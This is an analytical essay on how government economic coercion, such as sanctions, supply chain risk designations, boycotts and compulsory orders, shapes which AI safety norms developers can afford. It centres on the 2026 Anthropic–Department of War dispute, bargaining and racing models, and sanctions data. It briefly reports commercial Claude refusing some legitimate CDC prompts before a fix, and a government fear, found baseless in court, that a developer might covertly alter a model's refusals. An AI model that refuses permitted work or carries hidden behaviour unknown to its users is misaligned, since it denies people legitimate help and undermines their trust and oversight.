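# How state economic coercion could shape which safety norms AI labs can afford

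## Safety norms, their costs, and the economic tools of states

Safety norms are limits that AI developers set on how they build and release their models, and on how customers may use them, to prevent harm. Keeping these norms costs money because the developer turns away some customers, delays some products, and pays for testing and security that a rival may skip. Governments can change that cost because they buy AI systems, control exports of the chips that developers need, and decide who may trade on their territory. A state uses economic coercion when it threatens or imposes economic loss to make someone change their conduct.

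Suppose a military wants to use a company's model to choose and attack targets with no human in control, and the company refuses. The military can buy elsewhere, and the company loses one customer. But the government can also tell every firm that supplies the military to stop dealing with the company, which may then lose more than it can bear. In February 2026, the US Department of War (the Department of Defense's name since 2025) threatened to do this to the developer Anthropic over the company's limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Whether a norm survives such pressure depends a good deal on where it is set.

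### Where a safety norm sits

The easiest safety norms to find are usage restrictions, which a developer writes into a contract or policy to forbid customers certain uses. Anthropic's limits on the Department of War were only usage restrictions. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the company had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the department used its model, Claude.

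A government buyer can read the exact wording of a usage restriction before signing, and the developer can drop the restriction for one customer by editing a document while keeping it for everyone else. By January 2026, Anthropic's policy for the department already had fewer restrictions than its commercial policy, and allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. The department wanted an "all lawful uses" term, which lets a government buyer use a model for anything the law permits, regardless of the developer's own policy.

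When a developer trains a model to refuse certain requests, every customer who runs that model gets the same refusals. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Waiving a trained refusal for one customer generally requires a separate model. Anthropic built one, Claude Gov, which the law firm Jones Walker describes as fine-tuned for national security work and less restricted than the civilian model. This takes more work than editing a contract. According to undisputed evidence before Judge Lin, a finished Claude model can't be patched like ordinary software, so the developer has to train a replacement.

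Governments can only partly detect the refusals trained into a model. The Department of War tests each Claude model before deploying it, with prompts that imitate real tasks, but testers find only what they think to ask about. The department's lawyers told the court they feared Anthropic might "surreptitiously alter" a model in advance to fit its own moral views. *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (Parloff, 2026), a live account of the July hearing, recorded the same worry about undisclosed guardrails. Judge Lin found no articulable basis for thinking that Anthropic had tried or planned to do this. Still, trained habits are harder to rule out than contract terms, because a buyer can read the whole contract but can never be quite sure that a model lacks a trained habit.

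Live monitoring falls between the two. Commercial Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. On Claude Gov, the monitor records risk scores but cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

Release decisions cover who gets a model, when, and after what tests. Developers can make exceptions here too. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would deploy its new model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity work. It had briefed senior officials beforehand, and it later extended access to government partners. Outsiders can see a release, but they see the test results behind it only if the developer shares them or a law requires it. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model and run them without the developer's continuing consent. The release decision is almost the only effective safety norm for such a model, because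 whoever holds the parameters can train the refusals away and ignore the license.

Commitments to pause are promises to stop training or deployment if a model reaches a dangerous level of capability before adequate safeguards exist. A company may make the promise public but keep the test results that would trigger it private. A developer can hardly waive a pause in training for one customer, because training the model for anyone ends the pause. Security measures, such as guarding the parameters against theft, are similarly hard to relax for one customer, because one stolen copy defeats them. Outsiders can check these measures only by inspection.

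A government that wants to be allowed one forbidden use will tend to target the contract term that forbids it. The term is in writing and easy to delete, and the developer can reassure itself that the term still binds everyone else. To make a developer break a pause commitment, a government would have to pressure the whole company.

### What each tool cuts off

The Congressional Research Service's *Sanctions Primer* notes that US law has no single definition of sanctions. The primer treats them as coercive measures meant to deter or change behavior the government objects to. *U.S. Economic Sanctions*, also from the Service, lists export controls, import limits, tariffs and procurement bans among their forms. These labels overlap, so it is more useful to ask whom each rule binds than which label it fits.

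**Sanctions and boycotts.** Primary sanctions bar a state's own people and firms from dealing with a target, which then loses its customers, banks and suppliers in that state. Secondary sanctions penalize third parties, usually foreign, for dealing with the target. The Atlantic Council (2019) observed that the threat of US secondary sanctions alone leads many non-US firms to change their behavior, because of the dollar's power and the size of the US market and financial system. Some firms over-comply, cutting ties further than the law requires out of caution, so a target's losses can exceed those the rules require.

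A secondary boycott here means a government demand that its contractors stop dealing with a company, even on unrelated work. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced one against Anthropic, and the government's lawyers later conceded that no statute authorized it. Congress can authorize such a boycott. In *Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns*, the law firm Venable compared the announcement with Section 889 of the fiscal 2019 defense act, the "Huawei ban", which explicitly barred contractors from using certain telecommunications equipment even in their non-federal operations.

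The **Entity List** is the US Commerce Department's list of parties that others need a license to supply with controlled goods and technology. It restricts inputs, and its force comes from chokepoints, which are inputs or networks that a state controls and that a target needs and cannot easily replace. Advanced AI chips are the clearest example. The foreign direct product rule extends the controls to some goods made abroad with certain US technology, software or equipment. A chip plant in Taiwan that depends on US tools may therefore need a US license to supply certain listed companies.

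The Affiliates Rule would automatically extend the restrictions to any entity that listed parties own by half or more (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). The bureau, which runs the list, suspended the rule after trade talks with China, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Significantly Expands Application of Export Control Restricted Party Lists* (2025). The bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) continues the suspension through January 10, 2027. It also gives the legal basis of the list, a 2018 statute that covers foreign persons, so Washington cannot use the statute to list a US developer.

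A supply chain risk designation excludes a supplier from specified US government procurement on security grounds. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) identified two legal authorities behind the designation of Anthropic. Section 3252 of Title 10 lets the Secretary of War keep a source out of sensitive national security systems if an adversary might sabotage or subvert them. According to an analysis in Lawfare, exclusions under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 can reach further, potentially to all federal contracts.

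Courts have reached different results, under different statutes, on whether an openly stated usage restriction can be a "supply chain risk". Judge Lin held that Section 3252 concerns covert acts and hacks, not open positions on contract terms. The D.C. Circuit, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), upheld the exclusion under the 2018 act. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority required no bad motive, so a supplier's willingness to enforce its contract limits can count against it. CCIA is a trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, but the dissenting judge drew the same consequence from the ruling. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that in October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, so the reach of this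 tool is unsettled for now.

**Compulsory orders.** The Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 to boost production for the Korean War, lets the president require companies to accept and prioritize contracts for national defense. Bloomberg Law's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth's Anthropic Threat* (2026) reported that Hegseth threatened in February 2026 to use the act to make Anthropic give up its guardrails. Unlike the other tools, which take business away, a compulsory order stops a company from declining business. An analysis of the act in Lawfare distinguishes a demand for the same model without its contract terms from other demands on the model. The practical difference is large, because a developer can meet the first demand by deleting contract text but would have to build something new to remove trained refusals.

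A state can shut a foreign company out of its market altogether. In April 2025, China put 11 US entities on its unreliable entity list, barring them from trading with China or making new investments there. Beijing has since suspended the measures. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026) reports that the latest suspension runs for two months from November 10, 2026.

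Tariffs, which are taxes on imports, are poorly suited to pressuring AI developers. Developers mostly sell services over a network, so tariffs affect them mainly by raising the price of imported chips and servers. Tariffs also usually apply to a country's goods rather than to one firm. A state could use tariffs to push another state to change its AI rules, but this would put pressure on the regulator before the developers.

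States often impose or suspend these measures together. Ma (2026) reported in the state-run Global Times article *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* that Beijing had extended its suspension of tariffs, port fees, export controls and listings together, while Washington extended the pause on its own Affiliates Rule. A company affected by such a bargain may suffer a loss that it could not stop by changing its conduct. Such a loss can badly hurt an AI developer without giving it any information about which safety norms to keep.

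### Telling coercion from purchasing and regulation

A government that declines to buy is making a purchasing decision, even if the developer wanted the sale. The March ruling reprinted as *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling* noted that everyone, Anthropic included, agreed the department could drop Claude and find a vendor that accepts "all lawful uses". The judge asked whether the government broke the law when it "went further". Critics of the Pentagon's position made the same distinction. Reason's *Pentagon to Anthropic* (2026) called an end to the contract disappointing but not out of bounds, and condemned only the threatened designation and compulsory order.

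The test from here on is whether the threatened loss exceeds the business the government itself would have given. Anthropic's agreement with the department was worth up to $200 million over two years. The company estimated that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". That is a litigant's own estimate, but it would have to be many times too high for the real loss to be as small as the contract. Much of the gap seems to come from the boycott. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said publicly that the "vast majority" of customers would be "unaffected" by the designation alone. The D.C. Circuit quoted his remark in an April order, which The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) reproduced.

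A ban across all federal agencies is harder to classify. The test still counts it as a purchasing decision, because the purchases are the government's own. Judge Lin, however, treated permanent exclusion from all federal work, together with the boycott, as an exercise of sovereign rather than contractual power, partly because a public example is meant to deter other companies. The test also doesn't account for how much damage a government can do just by not buying, when it buys a large share of an industry's output. And it doesn't determine whether an action is legal, since a government can break the law by canceling one contract to punish speech and can lawfully put a foreign company on the Entity List.

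Coercion, in the sense meant here, singles out one company or a short list of them, and the state makes the penalty depend on what those companies do next. General regulation is different, even though it can easily cost a developer more than any government contract is worth, because it applies to every developer and no single one can bargain it away. Some measures blur this distinction. Hegseth's memorandum of January 2026 resembles regulation because it required "any lawful use" language in every department contract for AI services, but it governed only the department's own purchases, so it counts as purchasing.

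### What it means to afford a norm

A developer can afford a safety norm if it can keep the norm and still raise capital, obtain computing power and sell. It needs all of these at once, because training the next model takes money and chips, and investors expect sales. The tools strike at different parts:

| Tool | What it strikes first | Usual target |
|---|---|---|
| Primary sanctions | Capital and sales | Foreign persons |
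| Secondary sanctions | Capital and computing power, through third parties | Foreign persons |
| Entity List | Computing power | Foreign persons only |
| Supply chain risk designation | Sales to government and its contractors | Suppliers, foreign or domestic |
| Secondary boycott | Sales, and computing power if cloud firms obey | Any company that deals with contractors |
| Defense Production Act order | The freedom to refuse | Domestic firms |
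| Denial of market access | Sales | Foreign firms |
| Tariffs | The price of imported chips and servers | Imports from a country |

The big cloud companies that rent computing power to AI developers also sell to the US military. If they had obeyed Hegseth's announcement literally, Anthropic would have lost much of the computing power it runs on, and consumer goodwill would not have replaced it.

A company can afford a norm if it is able to keep it, whether or not it is willing to. It may drop a norm it could easily have afforded because it prefers the revenue. Refusing to drop a norm can also bring in money. The D.C. Circuit's April order cited "some record evidence" that Anthropic had gained financially from its refusal, namely Amodei telling staff that the public saw them as heroes and that the company's app ranked second in the App Store. An app ranking is weak evidence about the finances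 of a company that fears losing billions in revenue, but the cost of a norm still has to be counted net of any money that keeping it brings in.

States can use any of these tools to strengthen safety norms or to weaken them. A government can close its market until a developer adds a safeguard, or force a company to withdraw a model the government considers dangerous. The developer must then consider whether it can afford to go without the norm. A single buyer can even apply both kinds of pressure. The Department of War required Anthropic to undergo 18 months of security vetting for a Top Secret facility clearance, and later demanded that the company drop its usage restrictions.

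## Formal models: when a company gives in and when buyers turn to a permissive supplier

When a government threatens a company over a safety norm, the company has to weigh what the norm is worth to it against the losses from keeping the norm. Economists have formalized this comparison for coercion across borders, where a government presses foreign firms it cannot simply command. Their framework needs some adjustment to fit an AI developer, especially one based in the country applying the pressure.

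### The participation constraint

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Framework for Geoeconomics*, model a powerful country, the "hegemon", that makes take-it-or-leave-it offers to its own firms and to the foreign firms that buy from them. An offer combines a threat with demands, such as payments, limits on what the firm buys, or political concessions. The firm accepts only if

value of accepting ≥ value of refusing.

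If accepting would leave the firm 50 better off before the hegemon asks for anything, the hegemon can demand actions that cost the firm up to 50. The firm refuses if the demands cost more than that. Economists call this limit the participation constraint.

In the main version of the model, the hegemon gains its leverage by coordinating suppliers. A firm receives goods before it pays for them, so it could keep the goods and not pay. If suppliers act separately, a firm that cheats one of them loses only that supplier, but under a joint threat it loses them all. The firm then has so much to lose by cheating that suppliers can safely accept bigger orders. This raises the firm's earnings, and the hegemon takes part of the gain through its demands.

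A blacklisted AI developer gets no such gain. Its position is closer to an extension in Clayton and colleagues' supplement, in which the hegemon threatens to cut off firms that refuse. The threat makes refusing worse without making accepting better.

*Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2025) sets out when such threats hurt. A threat to stop buying works best when the target has few other buyers. Sanctions on Russian oil and gas had less effect because China and India remained large customers. A threat to stop selling works best when the target has no close substitute, as with the ASML machines that chipmakers need for advanced chips. So a developer with thousands of commercial customers can bear the loss of one government buyer more easily than the loss of its chips or cloud servers. Targets also prepare for such threats. A developer that expects one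 can spread its computing across several providers, or keep government work to a small share of its sales, so that it has less to lose.

This research concentrates on foreign firms because a government can tax and regulate its own directly. But when a government has no legal power to order a domestic developer to do what it wants, it has to bargain with threats, and the same constraint applies as with foreign firms.

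The firm in this framework counts only its own costs, which is a serious limitation for safety norms because they mostly protect people outside the firm. A limit on mass surveillance might be worth billions to the public but a few hundred million to the firm that keeps it. The firm will drop the limit once the threatened loss exceeds what the limit is worth to the firm itself.

How much a government can threaten also depends on what it controls. Farrell and Newman (2019) observed in *Weaponised interdependence* that networks of money, information and goods tend to concentrate around a few hubs, partly because newcomers connect to whoever is already well connected. A hub becomes a chokepoint when a state can limit or penalize others' use of it.

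Besides controlling territory, the state needs legal authority over the hub and domestic institutions that can use that authority. The United States and its allies had both for financial messaging, so they could cut off banks and whole countries. Farrell and Newman found that the United States could require internet communications hubs to hand over information, but had no institutions for ordering them to shut other states out.

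The big American cloud companies are hubs for AI developers, and the US government has jurisdiction over them. But in the Anthropic dispute, the government's lawyers conceded that no statute let it order contractors to stop dealing with the company. Without that authority, the threat works only if firms comply when the law doesn't require them to.

*Indirect Geoeconomic Influence* (2026) criticizes this kind of account for treating a target's response as a function of its place in the network and leaving out its internal politics. The criticism also applies to companies, because founders, staff and investors may value the same norm very differently, while the participation constraint uses a single value for the whole company.

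### A worked example

The figures here are invented, in millions of dollars. A developer values one of its usage restrictions at 300. This covers everything it would lose by dropping the restriction, including customers who trust it for holding firm, staff who would leave, and whatever its leaders would pay to avoid the harm itself. The developer earns 150 from the government and 2,000 from third parties. If it refuses the government's demand, there is a 0.5 chance that exclusion happens and lasts. Its expected loss is

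chance of exclusion × (government revenue + share of third parties that follow × third-party revenue).

If no third party follows, the expected loss is 0.5 × 150, or 75, and the developer keeps the restriction. If half of the third-party business follows, exclusion would cost 1,150, so the expected loss is 575 and the developer drops the restriction. The decision changes when 22.5 percent of third-party business leaves.

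The size of the government's own contract matters little here, since doubling it to 300 would add only 75 to the expected loss. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) notes that the Pentagon's February 2026 ultimatum to Anthropic threatened both government and third-party revenue. How many third parties would follow the government is an empirical question, and the closest evidence comes from sanctions.

So far the example assumes that a developer that gives in escapes punishment. The economist Schelling, in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, pointed out that a threat needs an assurance, perhaps implicit, that the victim can avoid the pain by complying. A victim who expects to suffer either way has no reason to comply.

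Suppose the developer believes that conceding would only lower the chance of exclusion from 0.5 to 0.3. With half of third parties following, conceding saves 0.2 × 1,150, or 230. That is less than the 300 the restriction is worth, so the developer keeps it. The developer would concede only if doing so brought the chance below about 0.24. A large enough threat can still lead the developer to concede when the assurance is weak, as the last row of the table shows.

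| Third-party business that follows | Chance of exclusion after conceding | Loss if exclusion happens | Expected saving from conceding | Restriction worth 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 150 | 75 | Stays |
| Half | 0 | 1,150 | 575 | Goes |
| Half | 0.3 | 1,150 | 230 | Stays |
| All | 0.3 | 2,150 | 430 | Goes |

A developer may doubt the assurance that no further demands will follow, because a demand to drop an existing norm is what Schelling called compellence. In *The Art of Commitment*, he distinguished compellence, which aims to make someone act, from deterrence, which aims to stop someone from starting something. Assurances are easy to give in deterrence because events confirm them as long as the other side stays put and nobody shoots. In compellence, the side making the threat has to show that it won't take a mile of ground and then come back for a second, and it can hardly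 show this in advance.

President Truman successfully used the threat of a supply cutoff against France in June 1945. French troops had occupied a valley in northern Italy against Allied plans, and Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until the troops withdrew. The French depended completely on those supplies, the condition was clear, and Truman could resume deliveries as soon as the troops left.

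Blacklisting a company is harder to undo. Schelling observed that the coercing side must be able to stop or reverse its action when the target complies, or the target has no reason to comply. A government can withdraw a designation in a day, but customers who have moved to a rival may have signed long contracts there, and cautious ones may stay away in case the dispute starts again. When many customers cut ties beyond what the designation requires, the threat becomes larger but the promise of relief becomes less believable. In the example, the developer can trust the government to keep its word and still see a 0.3 chance of lasting exclusion even after complying.

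A developer can also lose by conceding gradually. Schelling used the term "salami tactics" for pressure in steps too small to provoke resistance. Suppose the government asks for a third of the restriction at a time, and each third is worth 100 to the developer. Each new demand returns the chance of exclusion to 0.5, and each concession lowers it to 0.3. A developer that looks only at the current demand gives up 100 to save 230, three times. By the end it has given up the whole restriction, worth 300, for a total saving of 230, a trade it would have rejected at the start. It could defend against this by treating the first small request as the full one, but it would then sometimes refuse a request that really was modest.

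In Clayton and colleagues' framework, no target complies and then suffers the threatened punishment anyway. The hegemon cannot commit to future terms, but it keeps the terms of its current offer, and everyone has full information.

The worked example overstates the developer's loss because it counts all lost revenue and ignores what the developer saves by serving fewer customers. If serving those customers would have cost half of the revenue they brought in, the expected loss falls from 575 to about 288 and the developer keeps the restriction. The saving is smaller if the developer has already committed to pay for the computing power.

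Averages also leave out the risk of ruin. A developer that could survive losing 600 but not 1,150 may give in to avoid that risk, even if it values the restriction at 700, more than the expected loss of 575.

Finally, an observer can't work out the value of a norm from a company's refusal to drop it. *Pathways to AGI* leaves open whether Anthropic's refusal came from institutional commitment, commercial positioning, or an attempt to reach a compromise. All three would be included in the same 300, but they would respond differently to further pressure, since a refusal made for commercial reasons lasts only as long as customers reward it.

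### The buyer's side: quality leads and permissive suppliers

A government can also get what it wants by changing suppliers. A permissive supplier accepts uses or buyers that its rivals refuse. Suppose that only one developer restricts a use and several rivals allow it. The developer's quality lead is how much more its model is worth to the buyer, after any difference in price, than the best permissive alternative. The buyer accepts the restriction only while

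quality lead > cost of the restriction to the buyer.

Suppose the supplier's lead over its rivals is worth 80 to the buyer and the restriction costs the buyer 50, so the buyer accepts it. If rivals close the gap by 20 a year, the lead falls to 50 after eighteen months and the buyer becomes ready to leave, even though the restriction has not changed. Switching costs, such as retraining staff and repeating security approvals, have the same effect as a larger lead. If they come to 15, the restriction lasts twenty-seven months.

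Military buyers have reasons to lower switching costs. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) argues for systems in which a military can replace one supplier's model with another's, because a vendor's policies, updates or withdrawal of service can change what the military can do in practice. Such a buyer will also assign a restriction a higher cost than the loss of the forbidden use alone would justify, because it objects to needing the supplier's consent at all. If it puts the cost at 70, the original lead of 80 protects the restriction for only six months.

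When all suppliers impose the same restriction, a buyer that rejects it must do without, build its own model, or run an open-weight one. If the buyer would lose 400 by doing without and only 50 by accepting the restriction, it will accept, however close the suppliers are in quality. Open-weight models limit this protection because a buyer can run one without anyone's permission. How much protection remains depends on the suppliers' lead over the best open-weight model the buyer is willing to trust.

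The quality lead also makes the government in the earlier example less likely to carry out its threat, because excluding its best supplier means losing the better model. Suppose this lowers the chance of lasting exclusion from 0.5 to 0.2. If half of third parties follow the government and conceding would make the developer fully safe, the expected loss is 230, and the developer keeps its restriction. When rivals catch up, the buyer has less reason to accept the restriction and more reason to carry out the threat.

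The formal model leaves out factors that could reverse these results. A government may accept a worse AI model for a while to make an example of a supplier, and it may misjudge the supplier's lead over its rivals, which is hard to measure outside tests.

A buyer can also use both suppliers, with the restrictive developer's model for permitted work and the permissive supplier's model for the rest. The buyer then loses only the difference in quality between the two models on the forbidden tasks. The restriction may survive in the contract for years while the forbidden use goes ahead elsewhere, so a norm's survival at one company is poor evidence that it prevents harm. Only rivals' contracts can show whether buyers split their purchases this way.

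### Racing models

A well-known model of AI competition, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), leads to a rule very similar to the quality-lead condition. In the model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a randomly drawn capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise ends in disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e is the enmity between the teams.

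Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. It would then succeed with a probability of about s − Δ. If it holds back, the leader succeeds with probability s, which is worth s(1 − e) to the second team. Holding back is the better choice as long as s is no greater than Δ/e. So the leader can be only as cautious as

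safety = lead ÷ enmity,

up to a maximum of 1. With enmity at 1 and a lead of 0.2, safety is 0.2 and disaster has an 80 percent chance. Halving the enmity doubles the safety. If the lead shrinks to nothing, so does the caution.

More competitors usually raise the risk of disaster. When enmity is 1 and capability varies over the same range as safety, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a 67 percent chance of disaster for two teams that know each other's capabilities and 83 percent for five. If the teams know nobody's capabilities, even their own, the chances are 50 and 80 percent. Information raises the risk in these cases because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead.

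The model only partly fits government purchasing. Its teams give up safety to arrive first, whereas a supplier that signs an "all lawful uses" term gives up a restriction to win a customer, which may not make its AI system any more likely to cause a catastrophe by accident. The model also includes no state that rewards or punishes anyone. Still, a government that buys from whichever developer has the fewest limits increases what each developer loses when a rival wins, much as higher enmity does in the model.

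*To regulate or not* (2019) later changed these assumptions. In its model, development takes many rounds, and safe developers have higher costs and move more slowly than those who ignore safety procedures. The risk falls on the unsafe developer, which removes some of the temptation to ignore those procedures.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports how people play such a race. Participants based their choices on their opponent's last move and their own position, and those who had fallen behind chose the unsafe option more often. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) gives payoffs for a two-player game of this type. A safe move advances a player by 1.0 and an unsafe one by 1.5. Two safe players earn 1.0 each per round and two unsafe players earn 2.0 each, while a lone unsafe player earns 2.4 against a safe player's 0.6. On these payoffs alone,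 the unsafe move is always better, even when both players make it. The only reason to play safe is the risk of disaster, which counts against whoever is ahead. An experiment with these payoffs tests how people behave when safe moves earn less, but it can't show how much real developers lose by being cautious. The finding about players who fell behind does suggest that permissive suppliers are likely to be developers that trail on quality, since they can compete by offering fewer limits.

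*Racing to Ruin* (2026) identifies a bigger gap in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, where each team chooses only once and so can't respond to what its rivals do. When firms can respond, and disaster risk is high relative to profits, each would prefer to stop if and only if its rivals stop.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate. When the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a shared risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good. If they move only as fast as safety research, they avoid that risk, but their profits grow more slowly. When the risk is low enough, the firms race. When it is high enough, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms can keep to the pace of safety research without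 government intervention. At risk levels in between, both outcomes are stable, so the firms can still end up racing even when each would do better if both kept to that pace.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that can hide new capabilities until it deploys them can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, which makes pacing harder to sustain. They therefore find that knowledge of rivals supports restraint, while Armstrong and colleagues find that it usually makes a race more dangerous. The findings differ because only Fudenberg and Koh's repeated model gives rivals a chance to respond. That model seems to better describe developers who release models every few months and watch each other closely.

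The cooperation that Fudenberg and Koh describe depends on a disaster that would ruin both firms. A military that uses a model for mass surveillance harms the people it watches, but it does not end the profits of the supplier or its rivals. Self-interest may therefore support joint caution about losing control of an AI system but do little to support a joint limit on what governments may do with one.

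### Why joint refusal is hard to sustain

If every supplier refused the same use, the buyer would have no alternative, but each supplier could gain revenue by allowing it. Using the same invented figures, suppose two developers split the 150 of government revenue while both keep the restriction. If one drops it, that developer takes the whole 150, a gain of 75. A developer that values the restriction at 300 would still keep it, but one that values it at 50 would drop it, so joint refusal depends on the least committed developer.

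Coercion raises the reward for dropping the restriction. When the government excludes one developer, the customers who leave need another supplier, so a rival can win much of the 1,150 that the excluded developer stands to lose. With a 0.5 chance of exclusion, the rival's expected gain could be as high as 575, enough to tempt even a developer that values the restriction at 300. The rival gains this business only if it avoids exclusion itself, and complying is the surest way to do that.

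A government can also make the norm more expensive for companies it never threatens. Clayton and colleagues show this with the US campaign against equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. The equipment is more useful when others have it too, so each time the US persuaded a European buyer to give it up, it became less attractive to buyers the US could not pressure. Safety norms may well work the same way. Buyers treat a restriction as an ordinary condition of sale when every major developer keeps it, but if only one does, they see that developer as a difficult supplier.

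The benefits of holding out alone are small in at least one model. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, compares three labs that race with three that follow a common rule on how much computing power goes to making models more capable. In his illustrative scenario, the racing labs pass through the most dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they take 69 months, with about a 4 percent chance. If only one lab adopts the rule's pace, its rivals slow down only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the reduction in risk. Gan takes the 75 percent from a published scenario and does not offer it as an estimate, so the more useful result is the comparison between one lab slowing down and all three doing so. The model concerns speed, however, and a usage restriction could prevent some harm even if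 only one developer keeps it.

Developers have been trying to coordinate. In September 2026 Amodei called for slowing frontier AI development so that safety research could catch up, and Fudenberg and Koh note that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. On September 29, the chipmaker Nvidia and five AI developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to four layers of safety controls and audits. The accord has no penalties and does not limit the speed of development. Gan concludes that in his model it would not slow the race, because each lab still gains as much from going faster, although the audits could lower risk in other ways.

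*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that AI development is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Advocates of racing tend to describe it this way, which makes cooperation look hopeless. But if racing is dangerous enough to the racer, each side would rather hold back as long as the other does, so cooperation depends more on mutual trust than on either side acting against its own interest. This argument is strongest for catastrophic risks, which the racer shares. It is much weaker for government contracts, where the supplier that gives in gets paid and others bear the harm.

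A company can trust its competitors to keep refusing a state's demands only if it has some way to check. But the usage terms of a classified contract are secret, and a developer can build a less restricted model for one customer without its rivals learning exactly which restrictions it left out. A company that suspects its competitors of secretly giving in has less reason to keep refusing.

US antitrust law adds another obstacle. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrain trade unreasonably, which can include agreeing to refuse a customer's terms. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers in Washington, D.C., who defended poor clients had jointly refused new cases until the city raised their fees. The Supreme Court held the boycott illegal despite its political message. A safety motive is not a reliable defense. In *National Society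 of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the engineers argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous work, but the Court did not accept that competition itself was dangerous.

Neither case involved safety limits on a product. AI developers that jointly refused to supply autonomous weapons, without agreeing on price, would have a better argument than the lawyers did. But the government could bring the case itself, and the risk of a long lawsuit may be enough to deter the developers.

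Each developer may lawfully decide on its own to keep a restriction, even if its rivals publish the same one. But developers cannot safely promise each other to keep it, and a developer would want such a promise before risking exclusion. Competitors may lawfully lobby together for a law that binds them all, which would remove the permissive supplier's advantage. A department that wants the restriction gone would presumably oppose such a law, so the developers would need Congress to overrule it.

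## Sanctions datasets and the record of secondary sanctions

Nobody has measured how much other business an AI company would lose if it lost the government as a customer, so the evidence has to come from sanctions between countries. Since the 1980s, researchers have counted how often these sanctions succeed, and a few well-documented cases show what banks and companies do when they must choose between a sanctioned country and the American market.

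### How often sanctions work

Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007), in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, scored 174 cases from 1914 to 2000. They rated each case from 1 to 4 on how far the country imposing the sanctions (the "sender") got what it wanted, and from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the two marks and called the case a success if the product was 9 or more, which requires at least a 3 on both. The campaign against apartheid in South Africa got a 4 for its result and a 3 for the contribution of sanctions, so it passes with 12. Haiti's military ruler, Raul Cédras, also lost power, which earned a 4, but the sanctions got a 1 because they had set off a flight of desperate migrants to the United States, so the case fails with a score of 4.

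By this standard, about a third of cases succeed. Hufbauer's *Sanctions Sometimes Succeed* extended the count to 224 episodes in 2014 and found the same share. Hufbauer called the standard "tolerant" because the sender needs to have achieved only part of its goals. Success rates also vary widely. Sanctions succeeded in 46 percent of episodes when the two countries had been on cordial terms, but in 18 percent when they had been antagonists. Democracies gave in 47 percent of the time and autocracies 27 percent. Modest demands, such as freeing a political prisoner, succeeded about 45 percent of the time, while only 15 of 53 harder demands have succeeded since 1970. The United States succeeded in 10 of the 19 cases in which it acted alone before 1970, but in only 11 of 54 since.

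Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, re-examined an earlier edition of the dataset, which counted 40 successes in 115 cases, and accepted five of the successes. He found that direct or indirect force had settled 18 of the 40. He found no evidence in another eight that the target had made the concession. Six were not economic sanctions by his definition, and three were indeterminate. The five he accepted give a success rate of about 4 percent across the 115 cases.

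Much of this disagreement arises because the two sides asked different questions. Pape asked whether sanctions can achieve political goals without force, so he excluded cases settled by force. Hufbauer and colleagues asked whether sanctions made a substantial contribution, which they can do alongside military force. The eight cases without a concession are a more serious problem because they would be errors under either definition. Removing only those would lower the success rate from 35 percent to 28. Kimberly Ann Elliott, one of the dataset's compilers, debated Pape in an exchange that included his *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*. Pape accepted that economic pressure can be useful in purely economic disputes, and a dispute over the terms of an AI contract is partly economic.

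Both counts give little weight to cases in which a government threatened sanctions and never needed to impose them. Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi (2014), in *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005*, include such cases in a dataset of 1,412, nearly half of them trade disputes. Senders imposed sanctions in 845 cases and only threatened them in 567. If success means that the target fully or partly complied, 27 percent of all cases succeeded, or 37.5 percent of those with a known outcome. Counting negotiated settlements as successes raises these figures to 41 and 56 percent, though in a settlement the sender has usually conceded something too.

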